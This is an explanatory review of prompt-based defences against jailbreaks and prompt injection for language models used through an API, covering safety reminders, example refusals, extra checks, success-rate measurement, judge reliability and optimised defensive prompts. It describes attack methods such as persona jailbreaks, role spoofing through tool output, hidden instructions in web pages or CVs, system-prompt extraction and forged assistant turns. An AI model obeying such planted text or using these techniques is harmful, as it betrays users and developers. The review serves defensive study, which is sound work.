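# Prompt-based defences for language models used through an API: safety instructions, example refusals and multi-turn checks

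## What can a developer change when the model's weights are out of reach?

Prompt-based defences make an application built on a large language model harder to misuse without changing the model itself. They change the text that the model receives, or call the model more than once. A large language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most companies that build on the strongest commercial models never change the weights. They send text to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through an API, an interface by which one program calls another, and receive text back. Researchers call this black-box access, which means that a developer can use the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights, gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) or internal states.

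Providers train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce what its provider or developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. A developer with black-box access cannot retrain the model to resist either attack, but the developer's program writes or handles nearly all the text the model receives.

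### One sequence of text

The model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. The application keeps the chat as a list of messages, each with a role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, lists the common roles as "system" for instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. A formatting rule called a chat template joins the messages into one string, adding control tokens to show where each message starts and who sent it. In one of the guide's examples, a system message tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate and a user asks how many helicopters a person can eat. The template joins the two messages and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead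 of replying.

The rules, earlier conversation, documents and reply in progress must all fit within the sequence's maximum length, called the context window. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call must include the new question and everything that came before it.

A message's role also affects how much authority it has. In an early version of its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2024) distinguished messages from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, and also used the user role for any other data the model should see. Providers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions override the user's when they conflict, and the user's override any in a document or a tool's output. This ranking is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

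Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the old telephone network, in which control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new signalling system in the 1980s prevented this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases were fixed in a similar way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a program can pass user input to a database in a form that the database will never execute. A language model has no such form, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact.

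Current models judge who sent a message partly by its writing style and layout, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. In principle, models could tell reliably from the markers between messages, which are special tokens that typed text cannot produce. In one test, the researchers planted a message posing as the user's in information that an agent fetched with a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted task in 72.5% of trials, and every other model tested did so in more than 95%. The set-up favoured the attacker, since no filter cleaned the planted text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, traced the same confusion inside an open model, using simple classifiers that estimate from its internal states which role it assigns to a piece of text. The classifiers gave passages in the style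 of the model's own reasoning a score of 85% for reasoning, even when the markers labelled them as user text.

A rule in the system prompt therefore changes what the model is likely to write next, but it can't enforce a limit the way a permission setting does in ordinary software.

### What the developer controls

The developer writes the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules. The application receives the user's message before the model does, so it can add text around the message or decline to pass it on. It can also insert invented dialogue, including "assistant" messages that no model wrote, because the application assigns the roles and the model has no record to check them against. The developer can make further calls to the same model or another one, and use ordinary software to filter inputs and outputs. Many APIs also expose a few settings,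 such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

The provider controls the rest of the system. In the black-box set-up of *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the defence sees the incoming prompt and the results of its own analysis, but has no privileged access to the model's activations or token selection. The developer also cannot remove the provider's safeguards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. When a bot refuses a request, its developer often cannot tell whether the system prompt, the model's training or a provider's filter caused the refusal. A fair test of a defence therefore needs a comparison run without it.

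The provider may also update or withdraw the model without notice, which is partly why Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) left commercial models out of their experiments in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A defence tuned to one version may not work on its replacement.

### A pharmacy bot and what could go wrong with it

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a help bot on its website. It answers questions about opening hours, collecting prescriptions and the information in leaflets for common medicines. It can look up suppliers' product pages to find answers. Its system prompt describes the job and sets some house rules. The prompt also includes a staff discount code, which is unwise.

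Developers need to protect, among other things, the bot's refusal of harmful requests. A visitor might ask how to forge a prescription and, after the bot refuses, try to jailbreak it. Here the attacker is the user, and the provider's safety training helps the developer.

The user's own task needs protection too. A supplier's page might contain a hidden line telling any AI to recommend its brand of cough syrup, which would make the user the victim. Safety training may do little to prevent this, since recommending a cough syrup is harmless in itself. David C gives a similar case, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it.

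The prompt in this case also contains the house rules and the discount code. A visitor who asks for the code wants a short string of characters that no test for dangerous content would flag. In *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that simple requests were enough to draw internal instructions out of deployed products in October 2024, though they give this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happened.

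A defence can work well against one threat and be useless against another, so a success rate means little without the threat it was measured against.

### The same question under each defence

A customer asks the bot, "Can I collect my mother's prescription for her?" The table shows what the model receives with no added defence and with each of the three families of prompt-based defence.

| Defence | What the model receives, in order | Calls |
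|---|---|---|
| None added | System message with the job and house rules; the customer's question | One |
| Safety instructions | System message with the job, house rules and a rule against helping with unsafe or illegal use of medicines; a reminder to answer responsibly; the customer's question; the reminder again | One |
| Example refusals | System message; an invented request for a forged prescription; an invented reply that declines it; the customer's question | One |
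| Extra check | The ordinary list in one call; in another, an instruction to look for harm, with the customer's question, the draft reply or both | Two or more |

Safety instructions rely on the model's training to follow directions. A developer can put a safety reminder only in the system prompt or, as in the table, both before and after the question, which places it closer to the start of the reply.

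Example refusals rely on in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its input while its weights stay the same. *Chat templates*, part of the manual for the model-testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, describes how to do this for quiz questions by placing worked examples before the real question as alternating user and assistant messages. A defender replaces the quiz answers with refusals, hoping the model will learn to decline similar requests. However, a pharmacy's model might instead learn to decline questions about prescriptions and turn customers away.

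A developer can also have the model check for harm as a separate task, either before it answers, by assessing what the request is for, or afterwards, by reviewing its own draft. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, sort defences in general by this timing, into input-level, output-level and joint ones. Safety instructions and example refusals add some input to every call, whereas a check requires a whole additional call and usually makes the customer wait longer. Yin and colleagues shorten the wait by starting the request check and the answer together and holding the answer back until the check finishes, so the customer waits for roughly the slower of the two. A review of the draft can't run in parallel this way because it needs the finished draft.

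Nothing prevents a developer from using all three at once.

### Counting successes

Defences are usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked goals that succeed. These two rates can differ greatly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates generally count goals, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 98%.

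One study reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival's, but its own attack had 392 sampled answers per goal to choose from and the rival's had one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. A pharmacy bot that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries is therefore unsafe if a visitor can keep trying.

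The meaning of an attack success rate (ASR) also depends on where the attacks come from. A static attack set is a fixed collection written without regard to the defence under test, so a low ASR on it is evidence only about those attacks and close variants. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and revises the attack to get past it. According to research that Ye and colleagues cite, human testers working this way routinely reach an ASR of 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

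A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as a parent's question about how much paracetamol is too much for a child. They estimate it by running the defence on collections of harmless requests. Yin and colleagues measured both for their check on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. The check cut the ASR on one jailbreak collection from 29.3% to 10.0% and wrongly blocked 1.6% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench.

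### Who decides that an attack worked?

Measuring an attack success rate (ASR) requires a judge that labels each answer a success or a failure. The cheapest method is refusal-word matching, in which a script looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of how this method fails. A model was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent, and it instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The reply contained none of the listed phrases, so the script scored it as a jailbreak.

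The common alternative is a judge model, a language model used to decide whether an answer fulfils the request. Davis and colleagues ran one attack against one small model with three different judges, also small models, and got attack success rates of 6%, 10% and 88%. Part of that spread may come from the attack, because it also used the judge and each figure comes from a separate run.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four automated judges the same 596 answers, which people had already labelled. One judge, a classifier trained for this purpose, caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless, which inflates the measured attack success rate. The other three were small general chat models with a short grading instruction. They seldom flagged harmless answers, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Gao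 did not tune the instruction, and better wording might have helped.

Schwinn and colleagues compared purpose-built judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to score. The low accuracy therefore applies to contested cases rather than all answers, but those cases determine whether one defence beats another.

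Human labels are the standard for all of this, but they also reflect choices about what counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. Peng and colleagues object to that kind of scoring because it treats getting past a refusal as equal to obtaining dangerous knowledge.

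Judge error would matter less if it were the same everywhere, but it varies with the model and the style of its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect in a formula. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Those figures follow if it flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from the first system, and 76% and 16% from the second.

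Prompt-based defences are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because they change how a model talks. Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged, and changed nothing else. The three chat models used as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the trained classifier reversed 0.4%. A safety reminder or a set of example refusals may well lead a model to open with a sentence like this and then answer anyway. A chat model acting as judge could then record a lower ASR even though the answers were still harmful.

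## How much does a safety instruction in the prompt help?

The simplest prompt-based defence is a sentence or two telling the model to behave safely. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recounts that Meta evaluated its Llama 2 chat models with such a prompt and then released it as the default in its official code. Experiments showed that the prompt made the models safer, but Meta dropped it as the default after launch, giving up some safety for more helpful answers. It kept the prompt only in an example.

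### Self-Reminder

The best-known study of a safety instruction is *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023), which used models that are now obsolete. Many jailbreaks at the time put ChatGPT into a special "mode", usually by giving it a persona with no rules. The researchers reasoned that text wrapped around the user's message could also set a mode, which might override the one set by the jailbreak. They took the term "self-reminder" from psychology, where it means a cue that people use to keep themselves to an intended behaviour.

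Self-Reminder places text on both sides of the user's message. The text before it is "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!", followed by a request to answer the query responsibly. The text after it repeats the warning, starting with "Remember". Neither part defines harmful content.

Xie and colleagues took 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website. They dropped two that needed manual work and kept the 58 that had succeeded against undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. All but one of these gave the model a persona exempt from the usual rules. The researchers combined each prompt with ten harmful instructions, ranging from fake news to scams and malicious software, to make 580 attacks. They ran every attack five times on each of four models and report the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt.

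The last two columns of the table count goals instead of attempts. They follow from the study's rates for each goal, and a goal counts as lost if any prompt worked in any of the five runs.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, Self-Reminder | Instructions lost, no defence | Instructions lost, Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
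| Llama-2 13B Chat | 14.17% | 4.97% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.69% | 69.62% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Self-Reminder stopped most of the attempts on ChatGPT, but a user who tried every prompt on the website's list would still have got an answer to all ten instructions. The lowest ASR for any instruction was 8.28%, which is about five of the 58 prompts. Self-Reminder helped more in this respect on GPT-4, where none of the prompts worked for five of the instructions.

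The undefended rates are not comparable between models because the researchers kept only prompts that worked on ChatGPT, which raises its rate, and then used the same prompts on other models. The before-and-after comparison for each model is sounder.

The way answers were judged is another weak point. Two automated checks labelled each answer, and people reviewed only the cases where the checks disagreed. Xie and colleagues noticed that the reminder made ChatGPT talk more about its responsibilities as an AI. In Gao's later experiment, adding one sentence of refusal reversed many judges' verdicts. This suggests that such talk could have led the checks to miss some harmful answers, though one of them looked for a watermark and may have been less affected.

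Jailbreak prompts were especially likely to get past the reminder if they gave very detailed instructions for a specific output, or if they forbade the model to give warnings or mention being a responsible AI. Requests for misinformation also got through more often than openly criminal ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that words such as "blackmail" make the criminal requests easier to recognise, and that providers had probably done more to train their models against such requests.

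### Position, tone and a multi-step attack

Xie and colleagues also tested the parts of the defence separately, using only ChatGPT. Reminders before and after the user's message worked better together than either did alone. The one before helped more than the one after, even though the one after is closer to the start of the reply. The researchers guess that this is because training data often sets the model's role at the beginning of a text, so a reminder there does more to define the situation.

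They then rewrote the reminder as a warning and as praise. Every tone reduced the attack success rate, and praise reduced it slightly more than the others. The test used only ten instructions and one model, so it is weak evidence that praise works better.

In a separate privacy test, the researchers tried to get ChatGPT to reveal the email addresses of people who appear in a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They counted an attempt as successful if the model gave any address, right or wrong. For addresses at Enron itself, the defence cut the success rate of a single-message jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%, but that of a multi-step attack only from 93.2% to 80.0%. The share of multi-step attempts that produced the correct address fell from 56.0% to 46.4%. The multi-step attack included a forged reply in which the assistant had already accepted its new role, and Xie and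 colleagues think this fake agreement may have weakened the reminder.

The researchers called Self-Reminder "generally robust" to adaptive attacks, but their test was weak. They used two fixed templates that wrapped the jailbreak in text telling ChatGPT to ignore instructions outside the template. They knew the defence when they wrote the templates, but they did not revise them after seeing what failed, as a real attacker would. The two templates had the same aim, yet one succeeded more often because of its wording, so an attacker who tried fifty wordings would have had a good chance of finding one that worked better than either.

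### Ranking safety above helpfulness

Self-Reminder stresses safety but doesn't tell the model to put it ahead of helpfulness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argued that jailbreaks exploit this lack of priority. Providers train chat models to be both helpful and safe. Training teaches a model which goal comes first on plain requests, but may not have settled the order for unusual requests such as jailbreaks.

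The Goal Prioritization defence instructs the model that "you need to always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal". The model should refuse if an answer could do harm, and otherwise answer thoroughly. The prompt then gives two worked examples. In one, a user asks how to get good grades and receives a long, helpful answer. In the other, a user demands instructions for making a bomb and receives a refusal. Each example reply begins with a line or two of "internal thoughts" on whether the query is safe, followed by the final response. The model is supposed to do the same with the real message, and the application can hide the thoughts from the user. Goal Prioritization therefore combines a safety instruction, an example refusal and a brief check in one call.

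Zhang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions and had a trained classifier judge the 1,000 answers from each model. The ASR is again the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
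| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

The ASR on ChatGPT was 10.8% when the researchers removed the examples and 10.5% when they removed the internal thoughts instead. Both versions did much better than Self-Reminder, but the researchers did not report a version with both parts removed, so the contribution of the ranking alone is unknown. The exact wording seems to matter less. Across seven versions with different examples or a rephrased instruction, the ASR on ChatGPT averaged 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

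Zhang and colleagues also wrote four prompts meant to reverse the ranking, and these raised the ASR on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%. These prompts were also fixed texts, so the result is little guide to how well the defence works against an attacker who keeps trying.

Yin and colleagues, a different team, later compared both defences with their own method on Qwen2.5-72B and found the same order. Averaged over nine collections of fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 23.7% with no defence, 11.4% with Self-Reminder and 6.0% with Goal Prioritization.

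Those averages combine very different results for different kinds of attack. Against prompts produced by an automated random search, Self-Reminder cut the ASR from 83.0% to 21.0%, and Goal Prioritization cut it to 7.0%. Against role-play prompts collected from the internet, Self-Reminder cut the ASR only from 42.8% to 40.0%, and Goal Prioritization cut it to 32.6%. Self-Reminder's weak result is surprising because Xie and colleagues designed it with personas in mind. Part of the explanation may be how the answers were judged. Zhang and colleagues, who used role-play prompts from the same collection, left out topics such as legal opinion because it was hard to decide which answers were unsafe. Even so, developers cannot rely on a general reminder to stop role-play attacks on every model.

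### Giving the model a role or a task

Safety instructions in a system prompt tend to be either role-oriented, describing what the model is, or task-oriented, describing what it has to do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, at first without examples. Their role prompt begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and their task prompt begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses to user queries". Both then tell the model to refuse harmful requests.

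The researchers applied six well-known jailbreaks to each of 520 harmful instructions and used a classifier to measure the share of safe answers. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, that share was 75.6% with no defence, 98.8% with the role prompt and 93.1% with the task prompt. The role prompt therefore reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from about 24% to about 1%.

Qwen3-8B can also write out its reasoning before it answers. In that mode, its safe rate was only 52.0% without a defensive prompt. The role prompt raised it to 90.8% and the task prompt to 77.4%. These gains were larger than when the model answered directly because there was more room for improvement, but far more attacks still succeeded. The same pattern appeared on a second collection of harmful requests. Reasoning evidently does not ensure that a model will avoid giving a harmful answer, at least in a model of this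 size.

It is less clear that role prompts work better than task prompts. Two other models in the study, Pangu-Embedded-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, were slightly safer with the task prompt on the main collection, though Pangu was safer with the role prompt on the second. The researchers also tried only one wording of each type, and the wordings differ in more than form. The role prompt includes the phrase "always prioritize user safety", which is close to the central idea of Goal Prioritization. The task prompt has no such ranking, though a developer could easily include one in either type.

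### Does the instruction bring out training that is already there?

These prompts don't explain how to recognise a dangerous request, and Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder helps only a model that has already learned the relevant values. On this account, safety training gives the model its ability to refuse, a jailbreak suppresses that ability, and the instruction restores it. Their evidence was that Vicuna, an open chat model whose makers had put little emphasis on safety, still had an attack success rate of almost 70% with Self-Reminder.

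The Vicuna result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how improvement is measured. Vicuna's ASR fell by 17 percentage points, compared with 15 for GPT-4 and 9 for Llama-2. Its reduction was the smallest only as a proportion of its very high starting rate. Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, are a fairer measure when some starting rates are very high and others very low. Self-Reminder divided the odds of a successful attack by 8.5 for ChatGPT, 5.1 for GPT-4, 3.2 for Llama-2 and 2.8 for Vicuna. Vicuna still comes last, but only slightly behind Llama-2, whose developers had put much more work into safety.

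Zhang and colleagues' results suggest instead that the effect of a safety prompt depends on how well the model follows instructions. Self-Reminder cut the ASR of the smallest, middle and largest Vicuna models by 24%, 20% and 17%, while Goal Prioritization cut it by 39%, 68% and 72%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between sizes to larger models being better at following instructions. If the prompt only brought out safety training, size should have mattered less, because all three models had much the same training.

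The two defences may work in partly different ways. The word "responsible" means only what the model has learned to associate with it, whereas an instruction to assess the query and refuse if it is unsafe tells even a poorly trained model what to do. But the comparison doesn't isolate this difference, because Goal Prioritization also gives the model an example refusal to copy, and Zhang and colleagues tested the version without examples only on ChatGPT. Vicuna also had some safety training, since it was trained on conversations between people and ChatGPT, some of which presumably contained refusals.

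A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers wrote the opening words of a refusal and let the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma continue. The models usually continued safely, which considerably narrowed the gap between them and their safety-trained versions. The researchers also found that safety training had changed the models' predictions mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. An instruction that influences how the answer begins may therefore achieve much of what safety training does.

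*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even sharper effect in the base model Olmo-3-7B. The researchers started its answers with one short word, in two versions that differed only in punctuation and spacing. On unsafe requests, one version led to harmful answers 42.4% of the time and the other 0.2%. The model had learned both to comply and to decline before anyone trained it as an assistant. A developer's instruction affects the first words of a reply less directly, but these results suggest an instruction can trigger refusals the model learned from ordinary training text as well as from safety training.

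The elicitation account also predicts that a reminder will do little for models that rarely refuse. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested this with 72 language models, each controlling a robot in a simulated hospital room. They gave every model 270 harmful instructions with no jailbreak attached, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. A judge model assessed whether each response violated medical ethics. They then added Self-Reminder to the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate for these models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and no model ended below 71.9%.

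One of those 17 models, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, is an exception to the account, which otherwise seems to fit this result. Of the models tested with Self-Reminder in 2023, an earlier version of this one improved the most. In the hospital test it started at 93.3% and must have stayed above 80%, since no model improved by more than 13 points. The reminder did little even though the model had safety training to bring out. The most likely reason is that the model did not recognise the harm. Across the study, models refused openly destructive orders more readily than plausible ones, such as changing the settings on a medical device.

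A looser version of the account fits all of this better. An instruction draws on whatever the model has learned about harm and refusal at any stage of training, and it works better when the model can identify the request as harmful and has learned how to respond. A general reminder may therefore help the pharmacy bot refuse requests for forged prescriptions, which most models already recognise as wrong. It will do little to stop the bot from favouring one brand of cough syrup, so the developer has to write a specific rule against this and rely on the model to follow it.

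### Results on newer models

Telling a model what to look for can greatly increase how often it responds safely. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests split into pieces and scattered through long documents, along with a neutral question that required the model to put the pieces together. Adding a system prompt that asked the model to consider whether the combined information could do harm raised the share of safe responses from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for the open model GPT-oss-20b, and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. Evidently, all three models could recognise the danger much more often than they did unprompted. The instruction also made GPT-5.2 refuse 13.3% of a set of harmless but sensitive questions, up from 2.3%.

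Safety instructions seem to help less when a model has to carry out a procedure than when it answers questions. *MemEvoBench* (2026) measures the ASR over three rounds for agents whose stored memories push them towards unsafe behaviour. Adding safety guidelines to the system prompt cut GPT-5's first-round ASR from 49% to 29% on question-answering tasks, but only from 65.4% to 62.0% on workflow tasks. By the third round, the workflow ASR was slightly higher with the guidelines than without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar difference between the two types of task. The hospital robot was also acting on orders, but neither study compared answers and actions on otherwise identical tasks.

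GPT-5.2 is the most recent commercial model in any of these tests of safety instructions, and fixed attack collections may be of little use for testing its successors. In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores because the providers' own filters had blocked every attack before it reached the model. A developer's safety instruction could not have improved these scores, since it would not have reached the model either. Other models had more room for improvement, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 0.89 and Mistral Large 0.17 on the same scale, where 1 is safest.

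## Can a search algorithm write a better defensive prompt?

People wrote all the defensive prompts described so far by hand, and few teams tried more than a handful of wordings. A program could try thousands if it had a way to score them. Several research teams built such programs in 2024, borrowing the idea from adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. These programs leave the model's weights fixed and adjust the defensive text.

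### The defender's problem

A defensive text should hold up against the worst attack that it might meet. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, put this goal into mathematical form. Let *x* be a harmful request, *A*(*x*) the set of all jailbroken versions of it, and *d* the defensive text. Let *h* be a harmful answer and *r* a refusal. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the worst version, *w*:

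*w* = the *a* in *A*(*x*) that minimises −log *P*(*h* | *a* + *d*)

The defender then looks for the *d* that minimises this quantity, summed over a set of training requests:

−log *P*(*r* | *w* + *d*)

*P*(*r* | *w* + *d*) is the probability that the model produces the refusal after reading the attack and the defensive text. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is about 0.01 when the probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%, so a low loss means that the model will very probably refuse. Any change to *d* can change which attack is most effective.

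The attacker and the defender each minimise their own loss. Researchers call this a min-max problem, in which the defender minimises a loss that the attacker tries to maximise. The two descriptions agree as long as anything that makes the harmful answer more likely also makes the refusal less likely.

*A*(*x*) contains every possible rewording of the request, so no program can search all of it. In practice, programs have to use a few known attacks instead.

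### One round of Robust Prompt Optimization

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) searches for a string of 20 tokens to place after the user's message. Zhou, Li and Wang tuned theirs on the open model Llama-2-7B, using 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack. These were handwritten jailbreaks from a website, fluent rewrites produced by another language model, and strings of odd-looking tokens found by an automated search. Each round has four steps:

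1. The program adds the current defensive string to each request.
2. It generates fresh attacks with that string in place, leaving the handwritten ones as they are, and gives each request the attack that makes a harmful answer most likely. This is slow, so the program does it only once every 50 rounds.
3. For each position in the string, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a refusal more likely, and shortlists 256 of them.
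4. It tries 64 replacements drawn at random from the shortlist, measures the actual loss for each, and keeps the best.

The program repeats this 500 times, which takes a few hours. The third step requires the model's weights. The finished string may not make sense to a human reader, and models sometimes mention it when they answer short questions.

Zhou, Li and Wang tested the string on two benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests, they used the same kinds of attack as in the search. On HarmBench, which has 400 requests of more varied types, they used six attacks, four of which had not been used in the search. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the attack succeeded, first without RPO and then with it.

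| Model | JailbreakBench, fluent rewrites | HarmBench, fluent rewrites | HarmBench, average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

### Why a tuned prompt can overfit

The same string, used against the same kind of attack, cut GPT-4's ASR by 44 points on one benchmark and by less than 3 on the other. Different requests may explain part of the gap, since HarmBench includes topics, such as copyright infringement, that the search did not cover. But a real attacker can also choose a topic the developer did not train on.

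Most of the gain on HarmBench also came from one familiar attack. On GPT-4, the ASR of the odd-token strings fell from 22.3% to 9.0%, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the fall in the six-attack average. The proportion was similar for GPT-3.5.

These results suggest overfitting, in which a search finds something that works on its training examples for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. A string can lower the loss by disrupting a pattern specific to the known attacks, without making the model better at refusing in general. The loss is also only a proxy for safety, because it measures how probable a particular refusal text is, and a model can begin with a refusal and then comply.

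Zhou, Li and Wang give a formula for how well the benefit carries over to new requests of the same type. The probability that *n* training requests overstate the benefit by ε or more is at most exp(−2*n*ε²), which is about 14% for 25 requests and an overstatement of 20 percentage points. But this bound assumes the string was fixed in advance. The search chose this string because it did well on those 25 requests, so the real risk may be higher.

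The formula also assumes that the attacks stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may shrink against a stronger attacker than those in training. In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured an average ASR of 52.6% on Llama-2 when attacks took RPO into account, compared with 16.8% for a partly different set of fixed attacks.

### Token strings, readable text and vectors

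Three other methods from 2024 differ in the kind of prompt they search for. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), which also produces a token string. Xiong and colleagues' Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) produces readable text. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which produces a continuous prompt made of vectors, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before processing them.

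| Method | What the search changes | What it needs from the model | Evidence on API models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | 20 tokens after the message | Gradients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a string made on Llama-2 |
| PAT | 15 tokens before the message | Gradients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a string made on Vicuna |
| DPP | Readable text after the message | The probability of a chosen answer | None in the main experiments, which used two open models |
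| DRO | Vectors in place of a safety prompt's words | Gradients, internal states and a way to insert vectors | None possible, since a chat API accepts text and not vectors |

PAT keeps an attack string and a defence string and updates them in turn. It uses only this one kind of attack, but its loss for the defence string includes a term for honest users:

α × *L*(benign) + (1 − α) × *L*(refusal)

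*L*(benign) is low when the model is likely to give a good answer to a harmless question, and *L*(refusal) is low when it is likely to refuse a harmful one. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each loss counts. With a smaller α, the prompt stopped more attacks but made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

PAT cut the average success rate of five kinds of attack on Vicuna-7B from 70.8% to 1.8%. When the attacker knew the defence and had the model's weights, four of those attacks succeeded between 18% and 37% of the time. Mo and colleagues also report that all five attacks had exactly the same success rates against Vicuna-7B with Self-Reminder as with no defence, which is so unlikely that it may point to an error in the comparison.

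Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) begins with a handwritten sentence, which a language model rewrites into many variants. The program scores each variant by the likelihood of refusals to 100 jailbreak questions and of good answers to 100 harmless ones when that variant is in the prompt. It keeps the best variants and makes new ones by swapping words for synonyms, exchanging sentences between variants and using the language model to revise them. On Llama-2-7B, the resulting patch cut the average attack success rate over six fixed attacks from 51.5% to 3.8%, compared with 6.3% for Self-Reminder. On Mistral-7B, it cut the rate from 98.5% to 2.0%, compared with 48.2% for Self-Reminder. Attacks adapted to the patch succeeded 15.9% of the time on Llama-2 and 46.9% on Mistral.

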